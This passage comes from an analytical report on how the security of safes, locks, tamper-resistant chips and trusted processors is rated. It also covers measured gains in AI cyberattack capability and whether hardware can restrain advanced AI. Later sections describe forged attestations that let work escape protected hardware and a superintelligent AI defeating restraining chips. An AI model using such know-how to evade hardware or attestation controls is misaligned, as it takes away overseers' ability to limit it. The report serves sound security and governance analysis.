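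GSA has a stricter rule for new purchases of locks. The government keeps testing approved models, and if anyone develops an entry technique that affects a lock's integrity, GSA must remove the lock from its list of approved products. This partly solves the problem of reusable bypasses, because a lock that might pass a 20-hour test only because the method takes 2,000 hours to find would lose its approval once somebody found it. However, removing a model from the list does not change the locks already installed on cabinets.

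### Certified locks that opened in seconds

A safe's rating and its lock's rating come from separate tests. The VdS rules for safes exclude locks, which have their own European standard, EN 1300. In the United States, Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* explains that a rated safe may have an electronic lock if UL has listed the lock as Type 1. The time rating on the safe's label therefore depends partly on a certificate for a lock that another company may have made.

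In August 2025, the security researchers Omo and Rowley disclosed in *Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, that they needed only seconds to open certified electronic safe locks made by Securam. According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Electronic Safes* (2025), Omo said that one technique required "no specialized hardware" and that people could apparently get into almost any lock in the company's ProLogic line.

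The researchers had told Securam about both techniques in the spring of 2024 and planned to present them that summer. The company replied that it would refer the matter to its lawyers for "trade libel" if they went public. They presented the techniques a year later, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found them free legal representation, but withheld details that would have helped others repeat the attacks.

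Schneier reported in September that Securam said it would update its locks by the end of 2025 but had no plans to patch those it had already sold. Owners of those locks would have remained exposed unless they replaced them. They had also relied on the locks for more than a year after Securam had been told they were vulnerable, with no way of knowing this themselves.

After the disclosure, a TL-30 door that had resisted tools for 30 minutes would presumably still do so, but burglars who could open the lock would no longer need to attack the door. The difference grows with the number of safes. Cutting into 1,000 TL-30 safes would take at least 500 hours of net working time if each performed as rated. At ten seconds a lock, one person could open all 1,000 in under three hours, not counting travel.

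Researchers had been studying electronic safe locks for years by then. Omo and Rowley's list of earlier work includes a 2016 DEF CON talk on high-security models by a researcher known as Plore, and an analysis of a Securam Bluetooth lock by the firm Somerset Recon. Omo and Rowley's techniques were new, but researchers already knew that such locks could be defeated through their electronics. If the rules of a certification test do not require testers to look for a weakness, the test can miss it even when people elsewhere are already looking for it.

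It is less clear how far this applies to other locks. The researchers examined one maker's products, and a lock built to GSA's specification must pass a source code evaluation as well as 20-hour attacks. That should make a similar flaw less likely, though the specification's rule on new entry techniques accounts for the possibility that a lock could pass every test and still be vulnerable.

### The same questions about nuclear locks

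For an ordinary safe, a buyer can usually find out who attacked it, with what, and what counted as success. The public record on nuclear locks answers few of these questions:

| | Safes and government container locks | Nuclear locks |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Trained testers; two people in the TL-15 test | An intruder who can disassemble the warhead, in Taylor's estimate; people with a national laboratory's capability, in Stein and Feaver's claim |
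| Tools | Listed, with size or weight limits in some tests | Not stated by Taylor; implied by a national laboratory's capability in Stein and Feaver's claim |
| Knowledge of the design | Drawings and specifications; also source code for GSA locks | Not stated by Taylor; a set of drawings in Stein and Feaver's claim |
| Success | An open door, a hole of a set size or a retracted bolt | Unclear in Taylor's estimate; a detonation in Stein and Feaver's claim |
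| Resistance | Net minutes, man-hours or resistance units | Two to four hours for one early lock; no time for later ones |
| Samples | Forty for a GSA lock | No public number |
| Response to a new method | GSA removes the lock from its approved list | No public rule |

In the early years, Sandia had no specification to test locks against, so secrecy was not the only reason for the lack of public ratings. For later locks, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has no ratings or has kept them classified.

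Tests of safes also suggest a way to rate a lock that disables the weapon. Many safes have a relocking device, which blocks the bolts if it detects a burglary attempt. GSA requires its locks to have a similar mechanism, which stops the bolt from retracting if the lock's cover moves by more than a tenth of an inch. Testers continue the attack after the bolts are blocked, rather than calling the safe impossible to open, and the rating includes the extra time. A laboratory could measure a disabled weapon's protection in the same way, by timing a team with stated parts and equipment as it tries to restore function on a non-nuclear test model. This test would be much harder to run, and the resulting delay time might be measured in months.

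Shopkeepers need public ratings to compare safes from different makers, but the US government designs its own nuclear locks, so the officials who rely on a rating can read it in a classified report. Publishing the number of hours might also help thieves plan. Allies who host the weapons have a stronger claim than the public to know this figure, because their police and soldiers might have to find a stolen weapon before the time ran out. The United States could give them the figure and keep the test method confidential, as VdS does with its grades.

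## Attack-cost grading and field evidence for tamper-resistant chips

Chip evaluators award points for the time, skill, information, samples and equipment an attack requires, and add them up to get a score called *attack potential*. Timing only the final break-in could miss most of the work, because a laboratory can spend months developing an attack that then takes minutes. Time is a better measure for a safe, where most of the work is cutting the steel.

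The score is part of the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the score to those devices. The points below come from the February 2025 draft of the document's second version. ENISA's online entry for the same document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists the final text, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable version.

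### Points for finding and repeating an attack

Evaluators score each attack in two phases. *Identification* covers finding the attack and showing that it works. *Exploitation* covers repeating it on another copy of the chip. For this phase, evaluators assume a different attacker who follows step-by-step instructions from whoever found the attack. Each entry in the table gives the identification points, then the exploitation points.

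| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
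| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 chips 0/0; fewer than 30 1/2; fewer than 100 2/4; more than 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialized 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and operate the tools from the manual, while an expert can invent or adapt an attack. Design information is "restricted" if the manufacturer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement. Equipment usually counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialized if it costs up to €200,000, and bespoke if it is more expensive.

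The total points from both phases determine the level of attacker the chip can resist. A chip needs at least 16 points for a Basic rating, 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High.

The easiest attack determines a chip's grade, as it does for a safe. Certificates often give the grade as a code rather than in words. In the draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), for example, AVA_VAN.4 corresponds to moderate attack potential and AVA_VAN.5 to high.

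Time matters less in this score than in a safe rating. The time spent finding an attack scores the same 6 points whether it is five months or two years. Needing an expert rather than a proficient attacker adds 3 points, as much as increasing the work from under an hour to several weeks. These point values reflect specialists' judgement, and a total cannot be converted back into hours or euros.

### Two attacks with the same score

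In this invented example, evaluators find one attack on each of two chips. The first is hard to find but easy to repeat, and the second is the reverse.

| Factor | Hard to find, easy to repeat | Points | Easier to find, hard to repeat | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks, then half an hour | 5 + 0 | Three weeks, then five days | 3 + 4 |
| Expertise | Experts in two fields, then a layman | 7 + 0 | An expert both times | 5 + 4 |
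| Knowledge | Sensitive, then public | 4 + 0 | Public both times | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 40 chips, then one | 2 + 0 | Fewer than 10 both times | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized, then standard | 3 + 2 | Specialized both times | 3 + 4 |
| Total | | 21 + 2 = 23 | | 11 + 12 = 23 |

Both chips get the grade Enhanced-Basic, but they give an owner of 10,000 chips very different protection. Repeating the easy attack on all of them would take 5,000 hours of unskilled work, which ten people could finish in about three months. Repeating the hard one would take an expert 50,000 working days, or about 200 years.

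ENISA rates finding an attack separately from repeating it because certificate users need to know how much effort an attack takes once someone has published the instructions. In the break-even formula for a reusable bypass, finding the attack corresponds to the research cost and repeating it to the cost per device. The grade adds the two together, so a buyer who sees only the grade cannot tell whether the chip's protection comes mainly from the difficulty of finding an attack or of repeating it.

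Under ENISA's general rule, repeating an attack (exploitation) earns no points if every chip contains the same master key and the attacker extracts it while finding the attack. Finding an attack can earn up to 32 points on the five factors alone, so such a chip could in principle still be graded High.

### What the evaluators assume

Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a chip. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the highest level, so evaluators must estimate any longer attack time. They may extrapolate from measurements, but not from intuition or a lucky success. The chip's developer can challenge the score, and the certification body settles any remaining disagreement.

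Laboratories can also ask for samples with some protections turned off or with secrets the testers already know. This saves time, but real attackers may not be able to get such samples. Evaluators therefore score the attack twice, once with the samples, adding up to 9 points for obtaining them, and once without. They usually use the lower score.

An attack that takes too long to be useful is "not practical" and automatically receives a High rating. The threshold depends on how the owner responds. In ENISA's example, a card's individual keys stop working within days of the card being reported lost, so an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card instead holds keys for the whole system, an attack could still be useful after a year. Where evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time between card generations.

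Scores also go out of date. The effort of developing a new type of attack counts toward the score only until a date set by the certification body, after which evaluators treat the technique as known. Equipment also gets cheaper. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) put the price of a focused ion beam workstation, which can alter the wiring of a finished chip, at several million dollars. ENISA now puts low-end models in the specialized category, between €10,000 and €200,000.

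Attack-cost grading suits physical attacks on small chips better than attacks on large programs. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body, uses it to rate attacks but is also working on a method that accounts better for software, where evaluators may have to examine a lot of code in a limited time.

### IBM's three classes of attacker

An older approach classifies the attacker instead of scoring the attack. Abraham and three colleagues proposed three classes in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1991, and Anderson and Kuhn made them widely known:

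| Class | Attacker | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| I | Clever outsiders | Intelligence, but often little knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment |
| II | Knowledgeable insiders | Specialized training, potential access to most of the system and often advanced tools |
| III | Funded organizations | Teams of specialists, the best analysis tools and possibly the help of Class II insiders |

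The classes are easy to understand, but they assume that skill, inside knowledge and money go together. Anderson and Kuhn found that they often don't. Attackers on a low budget could rent time on an ion beam workstation, and students sometimes got access to professional laboratories through their coursework, so a Class I attacker could temporarily have Class III equipment. A points score handles this better because it rates equipment separately from expertise, and ENISA lets evaluators lower an equipment rating if attackers can rent the machine.

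Anderson and Kuhn thought the critical question was whether an opponent could get unsupervised access to the device. They described a bank security module that a service engineer could have compromised over two visits. Banks did not consider this a problem, because they kept the modules under observation in computer rooms and closely controlled service visits. Pay-TV companies had no such protection, because their customers kept the smartcards at home and could buy more to practise on.

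### Modules that erase their keys

Some devices respond to tampering by erasing their secret keys. The US standard for such cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer on the standard from the chip maker, summarizes the physical requirements:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, and a covering that hides the internal workings |
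| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects and responds to tampering at removable covers and doors |
| 4 | Detection and response across the entire enclosure |

The response should include erasing all unprotected keys and other sensitive values immediately. A Level 4 module must also protect itself when someone forces it outside its normal operating range or deliberately induces faults.

In November 1998, an IBM security card received the first Level 4 validation, under an earlier version of the standard (IBM 2000). IBM also sold a version of the card with weaker tamper detection, which received Level 3.

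None of these levels specifies an attack time or cost. According to NIST, the US standards agency, FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from a 2012 international standard. The edition that replaced it, ISO (2025), calls the four levels "qualitative". A Level 4 certificate therefore shows which protections a module has. Similarly, UL's rule for the walls of a TL-30 safe specifies their construction without requiring a timed attack on them.

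Erasing a key comes closer to denial than disabling a nuclear weapon does. An attacker with a well-equipped workshop might repair a disabled weapon, but cannot recover a random key if no copy survives. The protection still depends on detecting the attack before the attacker gets the key.

False alarms can also lead designers to abandon a protection. Anderson and Kuhn described a family of smartcard chips with a sensor for abnormal operating conditions. Ordinary fluctuations at start-up set it off so often that the card's operating system stopped using it.

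### Cheap attacks on server processors

Intel and AMD sell server processors with a protected computing mode called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It encrypts a program's memory so that even the company running the server should not be able to read it. The processor can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these protections.

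KU Leuven, whose researchers worked with the University of Birmingham, reported that Battering RAM required a circuit board costing less than €50 and limited access to a server's motherboard. Intel and AMD considered such physical attacks out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap required about $1,000 of equipment and direct access to the hardware, and that Intel also put it outside its threat model. TEE.fail required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026), and both companies again called the attack out of scope.

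Schneier (2025) noted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system kernel. This is little obstacle if the attacker owns the server. The attack itself takes about three minutes.

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for $1,000 from second-hand parts with simple tools, and concluded that an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for comparable equipment was vastly too high. On ENISA's price bands, that drop in price could move equipment from specialized to standard and take 4 points off an attack's total score, enough to lower a chip's rating from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic. The $1,000 covers only the equipment. The full bypass cost also includes the researchers' time and expertise, for which they gave no figure.

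The smartcard method does not officially apply to server processors, but it gives a rough idea of how weak their physical protection is. Suppose that finding TEE.fail took one expert more than a month, and that a proficient attacker could repeat it in under an hour, using standard equipment, public information and a few samples. Finding the attack would score 11 points and repeating it 4, for a total of 15, which is just too low for even a Basic rating. If finding it took experts in several fields more than four months, the total would rise to 18, which is Basic.

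The damage can also spread beyond the attacked machine. With a key from one server, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations for work that ran without any protection. They could also run work on graphics processors outside the protected mode and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check. Enforcement hardware for AI would have to prevent this kind of evasion. In the Secret blockchain network, all participating machines shared a master key, so the researchers could obtain it by attacking a single machine and expose the whole network's confidential data.

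### Out of scope for the vendor

The companies had published their threat models before these attacks, so they were not inventing an excuse. Chuang and colleagues acknowledged that server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. But many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine located anywhere, if it passes attestation. The networks' operators had often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment.

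Guarding the building reduces the threat but does not remove it. KU Leuven pointed out that maintenance staff or a government could get the necessary access, and that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. An owner might therefore keep trusting a compromised server, just as they might keep trusting a cabinet of classified papers that someone had secretly opened.

The vendors' statements also affected what they fixed. AMD offered no mitigations for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) or for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel did not change its position on physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). But AMD did release mitigations for a flaw that a malicious server operator could exploit through software, described in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

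Vendors sometimes fix problems that they consider out of scope. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another problem that required physical access and fell outside the threat model, but AMD had begun issuing updates in November 2025 as an extra layer of defence. The difference may be that this problem was in firmware, which AMD could update on processors it had already sold.

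The weakness behind TEE.fail is in the memory encryption hardware. Intel told the researchers that no update could change this part of existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) also concluded that a real fix would require new hardware. Intel's earlier consumer processors had stronger protection, but only for up to 512 megabytes of memory. The server version raised the limit to a terabyte and gave up some of that protection.

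For now, customers mainly have to control where the processors are. Some blockchain networks have started checking that a server is in a trusted data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places. Both measures rely again on guards and supervised access, so the chip no longer has to resist a determined owner by itself.

Location checks will not stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

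Tom's Hardware described another 2026 attack on AMD processors, called Fabricked, which works through motherboard firmware. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so the company cannot dismiss the attack as out of scope.

### When a grade and an attack disagree

A grade covers only the threats that the evaluators considered. The physical attacks of 2025 fell outside the vendors' threat models, which excluded anyone who could tamper with the hardware. A customer who relies on the same processor in a stranger's building faces a threat that those models left out.

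These attacks also do not show that smartcard grades are too generous. Smartcard evaluators assume that the attacker has the chip and unlimited time to study or modify it, so their tests include physical attacks. For a device that will be in an opponent's hands, a High smartcard grade is much better evidence of security than a promise that covers only software attacks.

Sometimes, though, a published attack changes the threat that a grade was meant to cover. The hard-to-find attack in the example scored 23 points, but repeating it from published instructions scores only 2. Many more people can then defeat the chip, even though the chip itself is no weaker and its certificate may still list it as Enhanced-Basic.

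Security advice about chips can become outdated within days. On 22 October 2025, Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) correctly advised that Battering RAM and WireTap did not directly apply to processors with DDR5, the newer type of memory, or to Intel's newer protected mode, TDX. Six days later, the disclosure of TEE.fail extended the threat to both, so buying newer servers was no longer enough to avoid it.

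### The attacks nobody reports

Published attacks are a biased sample of all attempts, because a team that spends six months failing to break a processor has much less to publish than a team that succeeds. Three published successes could have come from three attempts or three hundred, so they cannot give a success rate. Researchers also choose their targets, and may prefer products in which they already suspect a weakness.

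Some successful attacks also go unreported. Criminals who can copy pay-TV cards have good reason to keep their methods secret, and Anderson and Kuhn could say only that they "understand" some of the pirates' techniques to be in use. The published record therefore omits both failed attacks, which would make chips look stronger, and secret successes, which would make them look weaker, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

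Certificates fill part of this gap, because each one implies that skilled testers tried to defeat the chip and found no attack below the required score. But a chip that fails may never receive a certificate, and ENISA refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed examples of attacks. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many designs failed or how narrowly the others passed.

A published attack is better evidence of what an attack costs than of how often attacks happen. If other people can repeat it, it sets an upper limit on what the attack requires. Since TEE.fail, owners of affected servers can no longer assume that an attacker needs $170,000 worth of equipment. The lack of a published attack on another chip does not establish a minimum cost for attacking it.

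## Measured effects of AI on the time and skill an attack takes

The delay times and attack scores for safes, chips and nuclear locks are all based on the assumption that attackers are human, work at a human pace and take years to train. AI could undermine that assumption by doing work that now takes an expert's time, allowing less skilled people to attempt an attack, running as many copies at once, and making attacks cheap to repeat. Nearly all the measurements so far come from software and computer networks, and very few from hardware.

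### A hardened network that two models broke into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results for Zero Energy, the hardest of these networks. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model never succeeded.

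Unlike AISI's previous networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. It took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research. They started with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI told them only the objective (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

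| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is slightly weaker because its result leaves out runs that did not finish.

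The $168 is the cost of using the model both to find the attack and to carry it out. Safe testers, by contrast, study the drawings before the timed test begins. The $168 does not include what a real attacker would have to spend to first connect to the network.

Anyone who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have concluded that the network was safe from AI attackers. Similarly, the failed two-week attempt on an early nuclear lock showed little about what John Kane could do. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that its staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported.

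### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, so the result does not describe what an ordinary customer could do with the models.

The network also had no person or AI watching for intruders or responding to them, only automated protection software. A company that noticed the attack in the second hour and shut it out by the tenth would have stopped a typical 15-hour run. The test therefore measured something close to the attackers' task time, not the chance that an attack on a defended network would succeed.

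According to Zorz, a configuration error in AISI's simulation let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside of the network. The measured times may therefore leave out part of the work of an attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation.

Other limitations may have made the attack look harder than it would be in practice. The simulated network was small and new, without the neglected old systems that often help intruders. AISI thought better supporting software, a larger budget or guidance from a person could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

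Success in tests has not yet led to a visible increase in real attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that software companies were discovering far more vulnerabilities, but experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers may be slow to adopt the tools or may be using them undetected. Defenders are also using AI to find and fix weaknesses, which could offset some of the attackers' gains.

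### Less expert time

AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model's 80% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased almost sixfold each year. The previous November it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or a bit less than a threefold increase each year. Two models released in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

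Other groups have obtained similar figures. Results from METR, which measures AI time horizons for software engineering, imply that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The security research firm Lyptus Research tested ten professional experts and estimated that AI attack skills have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

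The trend is less precise than these figures suggest. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks are now too short to find the limits of the best models. Finding an attack on a tamper-resistant chip can take months, and a trend measured on tasks of up to 12 hours is not a reliable guide to work of that length.

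A time horizon also does not measure how fast a model works. A model with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes or in a day. In one AISI test, GPT-5.5 finished a difficult reverse-engineering task (working out how a compiled program functions) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds for $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). One run on one task does not establish a general speed-up. Someone rating a lock can better use the time horizon to judge which parts of an attack no longer need an expert's attention.

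### Less expertise

AISI grades its shorter tasks by the experience a person would typically need. The hardest grade, expert, corresponds to at least ten years in cybersecurity. According to AISI, no model could complete a task at this level before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The version of the suite that AISI uses for historical comparisons has 70 tasks, only eight of which are expert-level.

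These results measure what a model can do alone. A user needs little skill beyond setting up the model and recognizing success if it can carry out the whole attack. But if the model can do only 90% of the work, the user has to do the rest, which may require an expert. A high score on separate tasks therefore does not show that a novice with a model could complete an attack.

How many people could benefit also depends on who can get the models. A *closed* model runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can refuse requests or ban users. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months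 earlier.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organizations used different tests and different models, so the figures do not show that the gap widened between July and October. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, the model AISI had tested, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

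GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate continues to hold, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear around May or June 2027. This projection is rough. AISI cautioned that past gaps do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large advances closed models made in spring 2026.

### Parallel work

Copies of an AI can split the divisible part of an attack among themselves, as a larger crew would. They can also shorten an attack by each attempting the whole job, in which case the attacker stops when the first copy finishes.

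In the Zero Energy results, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, but the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin. An attacker who ran 12 copies at once, and whose fastest copy matched that time, would succeed in about a third of the median time. If every copy cost as much per hour as the fastest one, the total would be about $600, or three and a half times the median cost of a single run.

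Extra copies also help when a single attempt may fail. Mythos Preview completed another of AISI's simulated networks, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

Both calculations are inferences, because AISI ran the attempts to measure the models, not to test copies working as a team. They assume that the copies do not interfere with each other. In a simulation, each copy can have its own network, but copies attacking one real network might set off more alarms. With hardware, each copy may need its own chip and equipment. A lock that disables a weapon after a few wrong codes gives 1,000 copies no more tries than it gives one person.

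### Cheap repetition

A reusable bypass is cheap to repeat even without AI, so AI could make more difference where each target needs fresh research.

Epoch AI tested this on the Firefox web browser, whose developers publish fixes for security flaws before users receive them in an update. An attacker can study a fix to learn about the flaw. In a report of 29 October 2026 summarized by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model had to develop each attack, so the experiment measured repeated research rather than the reuse of a finished method.

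Cheaper research weakens the protection owners get from making every device different. Suppose a defeated device is worth $5,000 to the attacker and applying a known method costs $500. The attacker loses $15,500 per device if the research for each one costs $20,000, but gains $3,500 if it costs $1,000. Epoch AI measured the lower cost for browser flaws, and it is unknown whether research on chips could become as cheap.

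Open-weight models can reduce the cost further. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, according to AISI.

### Evidence from hands-on work

An attack on hardware usually requires someone to handle the device. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with manual technical work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

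A trial of this size could miss a useful effect. If it had two equal groups and 10% of the novices without AI completed the tasks, about 22% of those with AI would have had to complete them for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Laboratory biology and work on chips share some difficulties. Written instructions leave out things that experienced people do by habit, a small slip can ruin a sample, and a beginner may not notice which step went wrong. Correct advice from a model does not give the user manual skill. The trial is therefore a reasonable warning against assuming that good answers on a computer lead to success at a workbench.

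The comparison has limits. Cells grow slowly and may die for no visible reason, while a chip responds electrically within a fraction of a second, and software can record and analyse the response directly. AI could therefore take over more of the work on a chip than in a biology laboratory. Chip attackers are also often specialists, and a trial with novices does not measure how much time AI would save an expert.

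The models in the trial were also well over a year old by December 2026, and newer models are much better at interpreting some physical tasks. Scores on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which uses 60 photographs from three builds, rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Understanding a photograph of a half-built cabinet is still much easier than opening a chip without damaging it, but better advice on what has gone wrong might help a beginner. Repeating the biology trial with current models would test this.

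### Few studies of AI and hardware attacks

Few public studies measure how much general-purpose AI models help with attacks on chips or locks. Specialists used machine learning to find patterns in chip measurements before these models existed, but such tools help an expert with one stage of the work. Their use does not show whether a general-purpose model can plan an attack or guide a beginner through it.

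The closest measurement comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges based on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), but none in the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Because these totals combine software and hardware challenges, the improvement could have come mostly or entirely from software.

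The evidence from networks applies more directly to software attacks on hardware than to physical ones. A flaw in a chip's firmware, the software built into a device, is close to the kind of problem on which researchers have tested these models, as is the software-only attack on AMD server processors. An attack that involves opening the chip or connecting equipment to its wiring is much further from anything researchers have timed.

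### The physical steps that remain

Even with a very capable model, a person or a robot would still have to do some of the work. The middle column of this table is inferred, not measured.

| Part of the attack | How AI might help | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Finding a software attack that works from a distance | For a physical attack, time alone with the device |
| Equipment | Suggesting cheaper parts and explaining how to use them | The money and time to buy, rent or build it |
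| Samples | Planning tests that ruin fewer devices | Enough devices to practise on |
| Handling | Interpreting images and measurements | Somebody, or a machine, able to do the work without damage |

The physical steps in an attack limit how much AI can shorten it. If an attack takes *h* weeks of physical work and *a* weeks of analysis, and AI does the analysis *k* times as fast, the new total is *h* + *a*/*k* weeks. For example, if an attack needs four weeks of physical work and six of analysis, making the analysis ten times as fast reduces the total from 10 weeks to 4.6. Making it a thousand times as fast would save only about another four days, unless better analysis also reduced the amount of physical work.

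AI could also change who can attack without changing how long the attack takes. General Taylor's estimate for the Jupiter missile's lock, for example, assumed an intruder who could disassemble the warhead. Good advice from AI might give more people that ability while leaving the hours of physical work much the same. Hong and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that mid-2025 models would have had a large effect of this kind.

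The physical steps in an attack offer less protection when the attacker owns the hardware. TEE.fail, the attack on protected server processors, needs only cheap equipment and a few minutes with the machine. Most of the difficulty was in the research, the part AI seems most likely to make easier.

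## Whether delay is enough for hardware that restrains AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro think hardware for restraining advanced AI has to do more than delay an attacker. They want hardware that provably has no weaknesses, because a superintelligent adversary would find any that the designers left. Other researchers accept that a well-equipped attacker may eventually defeat a chip, and rely on inspectors to notice the tampering.

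### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something physically impossible. Their main proposal is the *provable contract*, secure hardware that allows an action only if it meets a formal specification (a set of rules precise enough for a computer to check). A graphics processor under such a contract would run only programs that came with a proof that they obeyed the rules.

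An AI that nobody trusts could write both the program and its proof, because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. The AI must not write the proof checker. One existing checker has only about 300 lines of code, few enough for people to examine.

For AI chips, the contract could include an expiry date or a limit on where the chip works. It could also require a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens without which the chip stops. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them can shut down every AI that depends on them.

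None of this works if an attacker can alter the hardware that does the checking. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want the device to have sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and other signs of intrusion, and to erase its keys or disable itself when a sensor detects tampering. They accept that an attacker who uses enough energy can probably destroy any device, so they aim to prevent the attacker from taking control of it. Ideally, designers would prove that the sensors detect "every physically possible attack". The paper lists this as a research challenge, not a feature of existing hardware.

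"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" uses Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that safety must be proved. Under the theorem, any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, the paper concludes that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find a way to do it.

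That argument is sound if the axioms describe the machine completely, but for a real device they may leave something out. If they omit the guard at the door, a safe device may have no proof of safety. There may also be a proof of safety for a strongbox that a burglar can still get into, because the axioms describe its lock but not its hinges.

### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

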